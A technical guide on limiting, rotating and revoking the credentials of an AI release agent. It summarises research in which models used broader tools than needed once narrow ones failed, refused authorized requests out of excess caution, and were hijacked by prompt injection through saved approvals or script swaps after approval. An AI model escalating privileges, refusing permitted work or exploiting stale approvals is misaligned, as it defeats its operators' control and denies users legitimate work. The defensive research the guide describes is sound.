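A release takes 30 minutes, not counting the wait for approval. The agent spends 5 minutes reading and tagging the code, 12 building the package (which needs no credentials), 2 uploading it, 1 updating the database, 9 installing the package and 1 posting to the chat channel.

| Grant | Total time that the five permissions are available | Available during the build |
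|---|---|---|
| All five for the whole task | 150 minutes | 5 |
| Each from its first use to the end of the task | 65 minutes | 1 |
| Each only during its own step | 18 minutes | 0 |

The total in the second row is 30 + 13 + 11 + 10 + 1 because the agent needs the repository from the start and the chat channel only for the last minute. Yu and colleagues found the same order in their CreepScope experiment, which counted steps instead of minutes.

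The last column matters more than the total because the build runs third-party code. If a malicious package requested an upload from the broker during the build, the request would succeed under a grant for the whole task but fail under either of the others. The package could still write to the repository if the agent kept the permission it had used first.

Granting permissions step by step means the agent makes five requests instead of one, and a refusal or an outage halfway can leave the new version published but not installed. The company needs a way to resume an interrupted release without giving the agent all the permissions again.

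The authorization server also has to check the order of the steps, for example by refusing a deployment token until the registry confirms the upload.

### Who decides what a task needs

When an agent's work follows the same steps every time, a person can list its permissions once. The list should be as specific as the service allows. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* gives the example of letting an agent write only to branches whose names start with "feature/" rather than to the whole repository. It also recommends keeping permission policies as code and having automated checks reject changes that break the rules.

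A test can show whether the list of permissions is too long. *Aletheia* (2026) examines the rule files that projects provide for coding agents. It runs a task with all the permissions a rule requests, then removes one and runs the task again. If the task still passes its tests, *Aletheia* flags the rule and the permission as suspicious. The release company could do the same with a practice release, but the practice release would have to include a failed installation. Otherwise, the test would mark the permission to restore the previous version as unnecessary.

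Permissions are harder to limit for open-ended tasks because nobody has listed the steps. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave people permissions by job role because they couldn't set them separately for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so the software that assigns it can also work out which permissions it needs. The agent then never receives credentials the task doesn't need, so it can't misuse them, however capable its model is.

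Permissions worked out this way can be very narrow. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that a request to send $100 to Bob should authorize only that transfer, whereas OAuth would typically let the agent make transfers in general. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that an agent asked to fix a failing test should not also be able to change the automated build.

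The text of a task can be hard to interpret. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. "Fix the failed release" could mean editing one line or restarting every server. The system should therefore read only the user's request, and do so before the agent opens any bug reports. The fixed ceiling on what the agent can obtain should still apply.

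### How well models judge permissions

A language model could read the task and propose the agent's permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. Given the instructions and the environment, the model had to list which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the task succeeded and whether an attack succeeded.

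Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning didn't fix this, as each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Results improved when the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need and then reviewed each item separately. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested.

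A model also decides which permissions to use when it picks a tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools that had limited permissions and three that had broader permissions, and any of the six could do the job. The simulation made the limited tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors. A model failed the test if it used a broader tool while it still had a limited one to try.

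Six models chose a broader tool over a more limited one in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9% of cases, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in about 2.6%. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 cases. It chose the broader tool straight away in only 5 of them, and in the other 48 it did so after one or two of the limited tools had failed.

Training two small models to refuse harmful requests sharply reduced their harmful behavior but did not reliably reduce excessive tool use. The rate of excessive tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed specifically at excessive tool use cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

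Telling models what privileges their tools have helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 tasks. Stating each tool's privilege in its description lowered the failure rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. But for most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a broader tool until the limited ones had failed. The best combination of model, labels and instructions completed 51.1% of tasks without a broader tool, up from 18.8%.

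Yang and colleagues gave every agent access to the broader tools. A company can avoid the problem by giving each agent only the tools its task requires, so that after a connection error, the agent retries or the job stops.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell who is entitled to give an order. It has 135 pairs of scenarios, and the two in each pair differ in one fact. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified employee in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes only if it carries out the authorized request and not the unauthorized one, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

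Siu and colleagues ran ten models in April and May 2026:

| Condition | Pairs passed | Unauthorized requests not carried out | Authorized requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees neither the author's status nor the user's permissions | 5.8% | 40% | 61% |
| Model sees both | 49% | 86% | 63% |
| Model sees both, and software blocks every unauthorized call | 63% | 100% | 63% |

In the first condition, the model gets identical text for both scenarios, so its few passes are due to chance. Agents face the same condition in practice. Siu and colleagues examined four related agent runtimes, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions.

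With full information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98–100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests and refused 32% of unauthorized ones. A common reason for refusing an authorized request was that the data was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Some failures occurred because the test stopped each agent after five turns. Without those cases, completion with full information would be 66.7%.

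All the models in this test now have successors, which may do better. The case for enforcing permissions in ordinary software still holds, because a permission check returns the same result however persuasive the memo is. The model can still help narrow a request, since a mistake there delays a job instead of exposing a credential.

### Approvals that outlive their tasks

Agents often ask a person before they run a command, and many offer to remember the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied how eight coding agents store these decisions. Four of them save rules that let later actions through without asking:

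| Agent | What the saved rule matches | Held-back actions that no longer need approval after 64 earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The command's name | 84% |
| Codex | The first words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. In Gemini CLI, a user who permanently approves changing the permissions of one text file also approves the same command for other files. Codex's rules are narrower but carry over to other projects. If a user lets it always run Python in a trusted project, it may later run Python without asking in a stranger's project.

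Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects prompt injection by running 508 simulated attacks on six models. They reproduced how the agents store approvals and gave each simulated agent a history of harmless tasks. With no history, no attack succeeded, because the system blocked any action that required new approval. After 64 tasks with broad, tool-level rules, 11.4% to 35.1% of attacks succeeded against four of the models. They almost never succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B and never against Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action.

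Narrower rules that each covered an exact resource, such as one file or recipient, cut the range for those four models to 1.2–3.9%. Limiting approvals to the current task cut it to zero, but that follows from the design, because none of the harmful actions was part of the user's task.

They also attacked real versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases, with five runs under each condition. Saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. In these attacks, the approved action stayed the same while something it depended on changed. For example, an attacker might replace a script's contents after the user has approved running it, and even a rule that matches the exact command would not detect the change.

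These increases are accurate only if a new prompt would have stopped the attack. If people approve such prompts without reading them, the saved rules add less harm than calculated, but only because the prompts already provided little protection.

An approval can also become outdated within a single task. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

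Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the approval in the same operation that makes the change. The approval service issues a single-use grant for one exact action, and the service responsible for that action uses up the grant when it carries out the action. All the evidence checked must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a document, then approves it for version 8 and withdraws the second approval. Without this rule, a check could combine the first approval, which is still active, with the fact that the document is at version 8, and allow a change that no active approval covers.

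In one experiment, agents fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to production before they finished. An ordinary service accepted all 12 uploads, while a service with the new check accepted none. When the check blocked an upload without earlier notice, the agents switched to a permitted test server in 11 of 12 cases, so the refusal did not make their work useless. In a performance test, the check added less than a millisecond of delay on average.

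### Which actions deserve a person's approval

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Reviewers who approve requests this often get used to saying yes, and Cloudflare warns that asking for approval at every step leads people to approve by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

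Approving each call in a release that makes 300 calls would take a person 50 minutes at ten seconds per approval, longer than the release itself. A classifier can make the routine decisions instead, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reports that this classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and misses 17% of those it should block. That paper says both rates come from production traffic, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) says the 17% comes from a selected set of 52 actions in which the agent overstepped its authority, which means the classifier missed about nine of them. That miss rate may be acceptable for edits that a developer can undo, but it is too high for publishing software.

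A person's approval is worth the interruption in four cases:

- The action is hard to undo, such as publishing a package or deleting data.
- It affects people outside the company.
- It gives the agent a permission that the task's usual list does not include.
- It changes the rules about what needs approval.

For a release, the approver should see the version, the destination and the list of changed files. The approval should contain a hash of the finished package, so that the approval becomes invalid if the package changes. If nobody responds within a set time, the request should expire.

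### Settings for the release agent

The company can now remove links from the release agent's chain of credentials, or at least restrict them:

| Link | Setting | What an attacker steering the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Workload key to chat token | The build platform posts the announcement itself, and the company deletes the agent's access to the token | Nothing in the chat channel |
| Workload key to database password | The secrets manager creates a five-minute database user after the registry confirms the upload, and the database tool can only add one release record | Add one false record |
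| Workload key to deployment role | The deployment tool opens a 15-minute session only for a package whose hash the release manager has approved | Install the approved package |
| Deployment role to token-signing key | The role may not read the key, request signatures with it or change the login server | Nothing with the key |
| Code-host token to the build platform's identity | The token can read code and create release tags but cannot change branches or build instructions | Create a false tag |

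The original inventory omitted the last link. The platform signs a statement identifying the job that the repository's build instructions define, so anyone who can edit those instructions can run their own program under the release agent's identity and request its credentials. If the code host can't separate tags from branches in a token, the company can protect the branches with rules in the repository's settings.

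The broker uses the registry token only once, to upload the package with the approved hash, so a single approval from the release manager covers both publication and installation. Before that approval, an attacker who steers the agent can use only the code-host token, and only during the first five minutes. The broker rejects every request during the build.

The company should test these settings by having the agent ask for each credential at the wrong step, for the wrong package and without approval. It should repeat the test whenever the policy changes, because one new permission for the deployment role could let the agent obtain the signing key again.

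## Rotating keys, and revoking them after a theft

Several of the release agent's credentials still last for 90 days or never expire, and someone may have copied one of them without the company knowing. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one, which can end a thief's access even if nobody has noticed the theft. Revocation means making a credential invalid before it expires, usually because its owner knows or suspects that someone has stolen it.

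### Rotating a key without an outage

If the company disabled the old registry token before the broker had a new one, releases would fail. Both tokens therefore have to work for a short time:

1. Create a new token with the same scope or a narrower one.
2. Store it in the secrets manager next to the old one.
3. Switch the broker to the new token and make a harmless test call with it.
4. Check the registry's record of when the old token was last in use, and wait until every program has moved to the new one. A program that runs once a month can take a month to show up.
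5. Disable the old token without deleting it, so that the company can restore it if a forgotten program fails.
6. Call the registry with the old token. If the registry refuses the call, delete the token.

The overlap, when the old and new secrets both work, has to last longer than any program keeps a copy of the secret. With a broker like Docker's, which keeps some secrets for 55 minutes by default, the overlap should be at least an hour. If a service allows only one password per account, the company can create two accounts and alternate between them, changing the idle account's password before switching its programs to that account.

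Rotating the token-signing key requires a different order because 20 services check its signatures. All of them must have the new public key before the login service starts signing with the new private key. They must also keep the old public key until the last token signed with the old private key expires. If the services update their public keys every hour and tokens last an hour, the change takes at least two hours.

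### Choosing the interval

*Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests a maximum period of use for each type of key. The maximum is one or two years for a private key that proves identity, like the workload key, and about one to three years for a private signing key.

NIST calls these figures rough guidelines. They depend mostly on how well an organization controls access to its keys, since an intruder is more likely to reach a key within two years than within one. NIST would shorten the period for more sensitive uses, and it lists staff turnover and the number of copies of a key among the factors to consider. But it warns that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often can increase the risk of exposure.

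Periods of a year or more suit keys in hardware. They are far too long for a bearer token, which a thief can copy in an instant. Reasonable settings for the release agent would be:

| Credential | Where it is | Replace or let expire after |
|---|---|---|
| Workload key | TPM | One year |
| Token-signing key | HSM | One year |
| Language model's API key | Gateway | 30 days |
| Code-host and registry tokens | Broker | One day if rotation is automatic, otherwise 30 days |
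| Deployment session | Deployment tool | 15 minutes |
| Database user | Database tool | 5 minutes |

Automatic rotation requires a credential that can create tokens, and anyone who steals that credential can create tokens too. The company should keep it in the secrets manager, where only the rotation program can use it.

### What a shorter interval achieves

If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime T, it has T/2 left on average before it expires. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

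An attacker who steals one key may be able to steal its replacement after each rotation. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a key. Either can take control at any time, the defender by rotating the key and the attacker by stealing it. Each move has a cost, and neither player knows who has control until they move. Both want to hold the key for as long as possible at the lowest cost.

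Suppose the company rotates a key every d days, the attacker steals it every a days, and neither knows the other's timing. If d is no longer than a, the chance of a theft in any one rotation period is d/a. The theft comes at a random point in the period, so the attacker then controls the key for half the period on average. Overall, the attacker controls the key for a fraction d/(2a) of the time.

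If an attacker steals a key once every 30 days, rotating keys every 10 days leaves the attacker in control for one sixth of the time. Daily rotation reduces this to one sixtieth. If the company rotates less often than the attacker steals, the share is 1 − a/(2d), where a is the number of days between thefts and d is the number of days between rotations. A 90-day interval therefore leaves this attacker in control for five sixths of the time.

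An attacker who knows the rotation schedule does better by stealing the key just after each rotation. Many attackers can learn the schedule because, as *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) points out, a thief can easily see when a key has expired. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend resetting passwords at random intervals. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyse, the time since the last rotation doesn't help an attacker predict the next one.

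Random intervals have a cost, which follows from the same model:

| Attacker | Share of time in control, rotation every 10 days | Share of time in control, random intervals averaging 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Steals every 30 days without knowing the schedule | 17% | 32% |
| Steals every 10 days, just after each rotation if the schedule is known | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Rotating keys at random times helps against an attacker who can return after every rotation, but it nearly doubles the exposure to an attacker who can't. For tokens that a program can replace, the company gains more from daily rotation than from random rotation.

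Frequent rotation can also make theft unprofitable. Bowers and colleagues give the example of an attacker who pays $10,000 to steal 10,000 keys and earns $4 a year from each. At $40,000 a year in total, the attacker recovers the $10,000 in three months. If the company replaces all the keys slightly more often than every three months, even an attacker who steals them just after each rotation loses money. At $1 per replacement, this costs the company about $4 per key per year.

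The same calculation suggests that rotation is a weak defence for model API keys. The thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day. If the credits were worth their full price to the thief and stealing the key had cost $10,000, METR would have had to replace it about every eight hours to make the theft unprofitable. Asking an exposed agent for its key costs almost nothing, so the key would have to be replaced even more often, and a spending limit, where the provider offers one, is a better defence.

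FlipIt treats the key as a single resource. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension, FlipThem, in which an attacker may have to take several resources at once. This resembles threshold signing, which splits a key into shares. Suppose signing requires two shares, an attacker steals each one independently once in 30 days, and the company replaces both every 10 days. Old shares don't work with new ones, so the attacker has a working pair for one twenty-seventh of the time, compared with one sixth for an unsplit key on the same schedule.

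### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

Researchers measure this by leaving decoy credentials, also called canary credentials, where thieves will find them. The results are mostly for AWS keys:

| Experiment | Where the decoys were | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 2023 | Public GitHub repositories | Under 5 minutes |
| CyberDesserts, May 2026 | A server posing as AI infrastructure | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
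| hrbrmstr, August and September 2026 | Fake workstations | About 10 seconds |

The times in the table have different starting points. The Palo Alto time, reported in IT Brew's *Honeypot finds cryptojackers moving fast* (2023), appears to start when the keys became public. The times from the two later experiments start when a thief read the keys, so the table doesn't prove that thieves have become 30 times faster.

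CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that several stolen keys were first used by machines that had never contacted the decoy server, so someone must have passed the keys on. Such machines were still testing a stolen key at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down, so closing a leak does little to stop the use of keys that have already been stolen.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who were looking for AI credentials in particular. Their program requested the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their settings, while pretending to be the web crawler of a well-known AI company. It then tried the stolen AWS keys on the cheapest of Amazon's own AI models. hrbrmstr notes that even if a company rotates its keys every night, such a thief could have a working key for most of a day.

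Even a very short lifetime rarely stops a thief from using a stolen credential the first time. If the thief needs time t and the credential lasts for time T, the chance that enough time remains is 1 − t/T. The last column below uses an attack in which an intruder went from first access to administrator of an AWS environment in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*).

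| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance that 30 seconds are left | Chance that 8 minutes are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 99.97% | 99.4% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 99.2% | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 90% | 0% |

A five-minute credential would have expired before that intruder finished, unless they could renew it. But five minutes is usually enough time to publish a package or read a signing key, so the company also needs narrow scopes. Some tokens can limit the number of requests as well as the time. SAGA, an agent management system examined in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), puts both limits in the tokens that agents use to contact each other.

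### How long leaked keys stay valid

Owners revoke leaked keys far more slowly than thieves use them. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports on an August 2026 retest of 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked over the previous four years. All had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did. The median age of the 2,903 live keys with a readable creation date was about five years, though they may have leaked more recently.

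Truffle Security found a newer key next to the leaked one in only 398 of those 2,903 cases (13.7%), and concludes that owners never rotated the rest. Even among these 398, some owners probably created a replacement but forgot to disable the old key (step 5 of the procedure above). The sample includes only live keys, so it can't show how many owners completed a rotation.

Most of the accounts appear to be abandoned experiments. Among those whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median for July was three cents. But 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's account.

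Automatic detection doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the Palo Alto experiment, GitHub spotted the exposed key within two minutes, and AWS restricts keys that it knows have leaked. But Truffle Security found 929 keys that still worked after AWS had restricted them. Their owners had not acted, in some cases for about three years. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* adds that the restriction still allows many damaging actions, so an owner who is warned has to disable the key.

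### When rotation does not help

Rotating a key fails if the attacker still has access to the system that holds it, because they can read the new key as soon as it arrives. If METR had replaced only its API key, its attacker could have used the SSH key they had added to log in and copy the new API key.

It also fails against an attacker who can still use a credential that issues others, such as the workload key.

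Finally, rotation can't undo what a thief has already done, such as publishing a malicious package.

### Signs of theft

Because the release agent's calls go through the broker and its two tools, the company can check for copy theft by comparing the broker's and tools' logs with those of the registry, the code host and the cloud provider. If the registry recorded an upload that the broker did not, someone else has the token. This check doesn't detect an attacker who is using the broker itself.

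Other signs are calls from an unfamiliar address, at an unusual hour or to a service that the agent never uses. In one of the CyberDesserts cases, a thief used a key to check its identity and then tried storage, email and notifications within about six minutes. CyberDesserts suggests an alarm for any key that contacts at least three of these four AWS services from one address within ten minutes. But AWS usually takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver the log entries, so the thief may finish before the alarm goes off.

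Unusual spending is a slower sign but easy to monitor. At METR's average rate of loss, an alert for $5,000 of unexplained usage would have gone off in a little over four hours instead of three weeks. The alert would have had to measure usage, since METR never received a bill. Truffle Security could read the budget settings behind 2,754 leaked keys, and only 9.5% of those accounts had any alert. METR now also monitors for unusual use of its API keys and has shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

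#### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials can reveal a theft sooner. hrbrmstr used real AWS credentials for a role whose policy denied every action. The thieves got nothing from them except, in some cases, confirmation that the key existed, which AWS provides for any valid key. That confirmation probably made the decoys more convincing.

The company should put a different decoy in each place where a thief might look, such as the build server's settings file, the agent's saved memory and the secrets manager. Atlassian, a software company that built a system for this, attaches a note to each decoy saying where it is stored, so an alert also shows which place the thief has read.

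Decoys can miss a theft. According to Conference Intel's *Sweet Deception* (2025), a summary of a talk by security researcher Nick Frichette, AWS doesn't log every type of call, and some suppliers' decoys have names that give them away. A careful thief might also take only the credentials they came for. An alert is strong evidence of an intrusion once the company has checked that its own agent didn't try the decoy, but the company can't assume it is safe just because there was no alert.

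Decoys in public places are less informative because leaked keys attract security companies and researchers as well as thieves. When an instructor at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, attempts to use them began within minutes, but nearly all came from a single company.

### What to do after a theft

The order of the response matters because an attacker who still has access can undo later steps:

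1. Stop the agent, disconnect its machine from the network and save a copy of the disk for investigators.
2. Build a new machine from a clean image. It is hard to be sure that nothing remains on the old one.
3. Disable the credentials that can issue others.
4. Disable the credentials they issued, including open sessions.
5. Put new credentials on the new machine only.
6. Search for anything the attacker created, such as SSH keys, user accounts, tokens and published packages.

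METR followed much the same course. It copied the disk of the server and that of the researcher's laptop, and wiped the laptop afterwards.

The release agent's original chain shows why a company should revoke parent credentials before their children. If the company had ended the deployment session first, the attacker could have used the workload key to open another. Disabling the workload key first prevents this, but it doesn't end a session that is already open, so the company still has to end that session separately.

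Sometimes the company has to block a child credential before its parents. If the attacker is uploading malicious packages, the company should block the registry token immediately, then block its parents and check that nobody has created another token in the meantime. If two credentials can each be used to obtain the other, the company has to disable both at the same time.

In a planned rotation, the old and new keys both work for a time. After a theft there should be no such overlap, because the thief can use the old key for as long as it works. The company has to accept that some programs will fail until they get the new key.

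An organization should also check each service before turning it back on. In May 2026, METR learned that another group of attackers was targeting it and took nearly all its public services offline. A few days later, it restored one without noticing a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug.

#### Tokens that services check offline

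Many services check an access token's signature, expiry time and scope without contacting the authorization server that issued it. This is fast and works even when that server is down. But if the authorization server revokes the token, these services keep accepting it until it expires.

The company can choose among four remedies:

| Remedy | When the stolen token stops working | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
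| Wait for it to expire | At most one lifetime after issue | The thief can use it until then |
| Have the service ask the authorization server at every call | At the next call | An outage of that server stops every service |
| Send the services a list of revoked tokens | When each service next updates its list | The company must know which tokens to list |
| Remove the public key that verifies it | When each service next updates its keys | Every other token signed with that key stops working too |

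The release agent's deployment token lasts 15 minutes and can install only an approved package, so waiting for it to expire is acceptable. If someone has stolen the token-signing key itself, only the last remedy works. The thief can keep creating tokens that the login service has never seen, with any expiry date, so waiting for tokens to expire doesn't help and no list of tokens to revoke would be complete.

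### Revoking verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential raises the same problem, because a verifier can check the issuer's signature offline. The usual solution is a status list. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long list of bits and publishes the signed list. A verifier downloads the list and looks up the credential's bit, where 1 means revoked. The W3C's version has at least 131,072 entries, so a download doesn't tell the issuer which credential the verifier is checking.

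If the registry still accepted the company's 90-day publishing credential and downloaded the status list once an hour, a thief could publish for up to an hour after the company revoked the credential. The registry should also refuse publishing requests when the list is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker who can block the download can keep using a revoked credential.

#### Replacing keys in a DID document

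A company that uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs) can rotate an agent's key by adding a new public key to the agent's DID document, switching the agent to the new key, and then removing the old one. After a theft, the company removes the old key immediately, although verifiers with a stored copy of the document may accept that key for a while longer.

Replacing a stolen key in the agent's DID document stops the thief if the issuer named the agent's DID in the credential, because the verifier looks up the current key and rejects the old one. In Fett and colleagues' format, the credential can instead contain the agent's public key. The verifier then never consults the DID document for that key, so removing it there has no effect, and the company has to revoke the credential and issue another for the new key.

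If a thief has stolen the company's issuing key, removing the key from the company's own DID document invalidates every credential it ever signed, so the company has to reissue the genuine ones. Verifiers can't accept a credential just because it is dated before the theft, since the thief can backdate a forged one. According to NIST's draft, an old signature may keep some value if independent evidence, such as a trusted timestamp, shows that it existed before the theft.

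The company should keep the key that authorizes changes to the DID document offline, away from the agent, so that a thief can't put a removed key back. It should also choose a DID method that allows these changes. With did:key, one of the simplest methods, the identifier is made from the public key, so replacing the key means replacing the identifier everywhere.

#### No central party to announce it

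Inside one company, an administrator can disable an agent everywhere. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, and that the controls move beyond the reach of the organization that runs the agent. The company can revoke its own credentials, but it can't make verifiers check its revocation list. If another organization accepted the stolen credential and issued a new one with broader permissions, only that organization can revoke the new one. The company therefore needs a record of every outside issuer and verifier its agent has dealt with, and a contact at each.

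*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a shared ledger. When a monitoring system detects a compromised agent, a program on the ledger replaces the agent's keys or deactivates its DID and revokes all its credentials. The platform stops renewing the agent's short-lived certificate, but other agents accept it until it expires unless they also check the ledger. A false alarm would disable a healthy agent everywhere at once, so the company should test the monitoring system before letting it trigger these changes.

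A central registry makes revocation simpler but adds a single point of failure. Laws and colleagues show that a compromised SAGA provider can silently discard an owner's request to revoke an agent. One of their remedies uses test agents to send the provider requests and check its answers. This remedy kept about 85% of normal throughput, while a design that replicates the provider to withstand compromised copies kept about 1%. After revoking a credential for any service, a company should try to use it to confirm that it no longer works.

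### A timed drill for the release agent

The company should practise the whole response before it needs it. For the drill, it sets up practice copies of the package, the repository and the database, so that a mistake can't affect customers. A tester then plays an attacker who has taken over the broker on the build server. The tester:

- copies the practice code-host and registry tokens to an outside machine
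- adds an SSH key to the build server
- uses the workload key in the TPM to get a database user, and obtains a deployment token for an approved package
- uploads an unapproved version of the practice package with the copied registry token
- tries a decoy credential from the build server

The people responding know that a drill will take place that month but not when. The clock starts when the tester tries the decoy.

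| Deadline | Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Notice the theft | The alert reaches the person on call and names the build server |
| 15 minutes | Isolate the build server and save its disk | The tester's SSH connection no longer works |
| 20 minutes | Disable the workload key | The secrets manager and authorization server refuse it |
| 30 minutes | Disable the copied tokens | The code host and registry refuse both from the outside machine |
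| 35 minutes | End all remaining access | The database refuses the tester's user, and the deployment tool refuses the tester's token |
| 1 hour | Find what the attacker did | The team has found the SSH key and withdrawn the unapproved version |
| 4 hours | Restore the service | A new server completes a practice release with new credentials, and all the old ones still fail |

The deadline is 35 minutes because the tester could obtain a last deployment token just before the company disables the workload key at 20 minutes, and that token lasts 15 minutes. A company that needs to end access sooner has to shorten the token's lifetime or have the deployment tool check the token with the authorization server at each call.

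A thief who copies the registry token can bypass the broker's check of the approved hash, and 30 minutes is ample time to upload an unapproved version. The test includes a search for damage to catch cases like this. The team finds the unapproved version by comparing the hash of every recent version in the registry with the approved hashes.

The company fails the drill if an old credential still works after its deadline, if anyone puts a new credential on the old server, or if a step depends on one person who is away. It should repeat the drill after every change to the agent's credentials and at least twice a year, with a different starting point each time. One run should begin without a decoy alert, so the team has to find the theft in the logs.
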